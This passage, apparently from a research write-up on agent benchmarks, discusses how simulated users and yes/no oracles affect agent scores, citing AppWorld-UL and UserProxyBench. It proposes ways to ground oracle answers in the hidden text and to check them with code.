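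An agent can score differently with two simulated users even if an audit would find no critical errors by either user. Suppose an agent forgets to ask for a necessary fact in 15% of tasks and completes all the others. It would score 100% with a user that volunteers everything and 85% with one that waits to be asked, though neither user has made a task impossible. Early disclosure mattered little for GPT-5.5, which usually asks for what it needs, but it could matter more for a weaker agent. The choice of user could then change the gap between two agents as well as their scores.

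*AppWorld-UL* supports this explanation. Its simulated user can give only the facts on its list, so models playing the user have little room to differ in what they disclose. When Chen and colleagues used three models as the user, the agent's score varied only from 39.2% to 44.5%. All three came from OpenAI, however, and a more varied set might have produced a wider range.

### What yes/no oracles can borrow

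The most useful habit is to check answers in successful episodes as well as failed ones, because a yes/no oracle's mistakes can also help the agent. In the puzzle about the dead man's letter, the text doesn't say whether the coffin was empty. If the agent asks and the oracle answers "yes", it invents a fact that leads the agent straight to the faked death. Annotators should record whether each error made the puzzle harder, made it easier or had no effect, because the division into critical and benign errors leaves out those that help.

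Tying each reply to a specific passage would also work well for oracles. The simulated user in *AppWorld-UL* identifies the matching entry on its list before it answers, and the criteria in *UserProxyBench* quote the script. An oracle could privately copy the sentence of the hidden truth that supports its "yes" or "no". A program could then check that the sentence appears in the text, and an annotator could judge the answer without rereading the whole story. A correct "unknown" has no supporting sentence, so an annotator would still have to read the whole story to check an "unknown" reply.

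Code should check the replies where part of the hidden truth is a table or a program state, because the 23 missed actions in telecom show that a grading model can overlook plain facts. Price is a poor guide to an answerer's quality, since Gemma-31B had higher fidelity than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at less than a tenth of the cost per conversation.

A yes/no oracle should not have a persona or imitate human vagueness. These features make sense when a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do with customers, in which case its designers need to test a sample of tasks with real people. In a situation puzzle, an oracle that forgets details or answers impatiently only adds errors that the agent can't detect.
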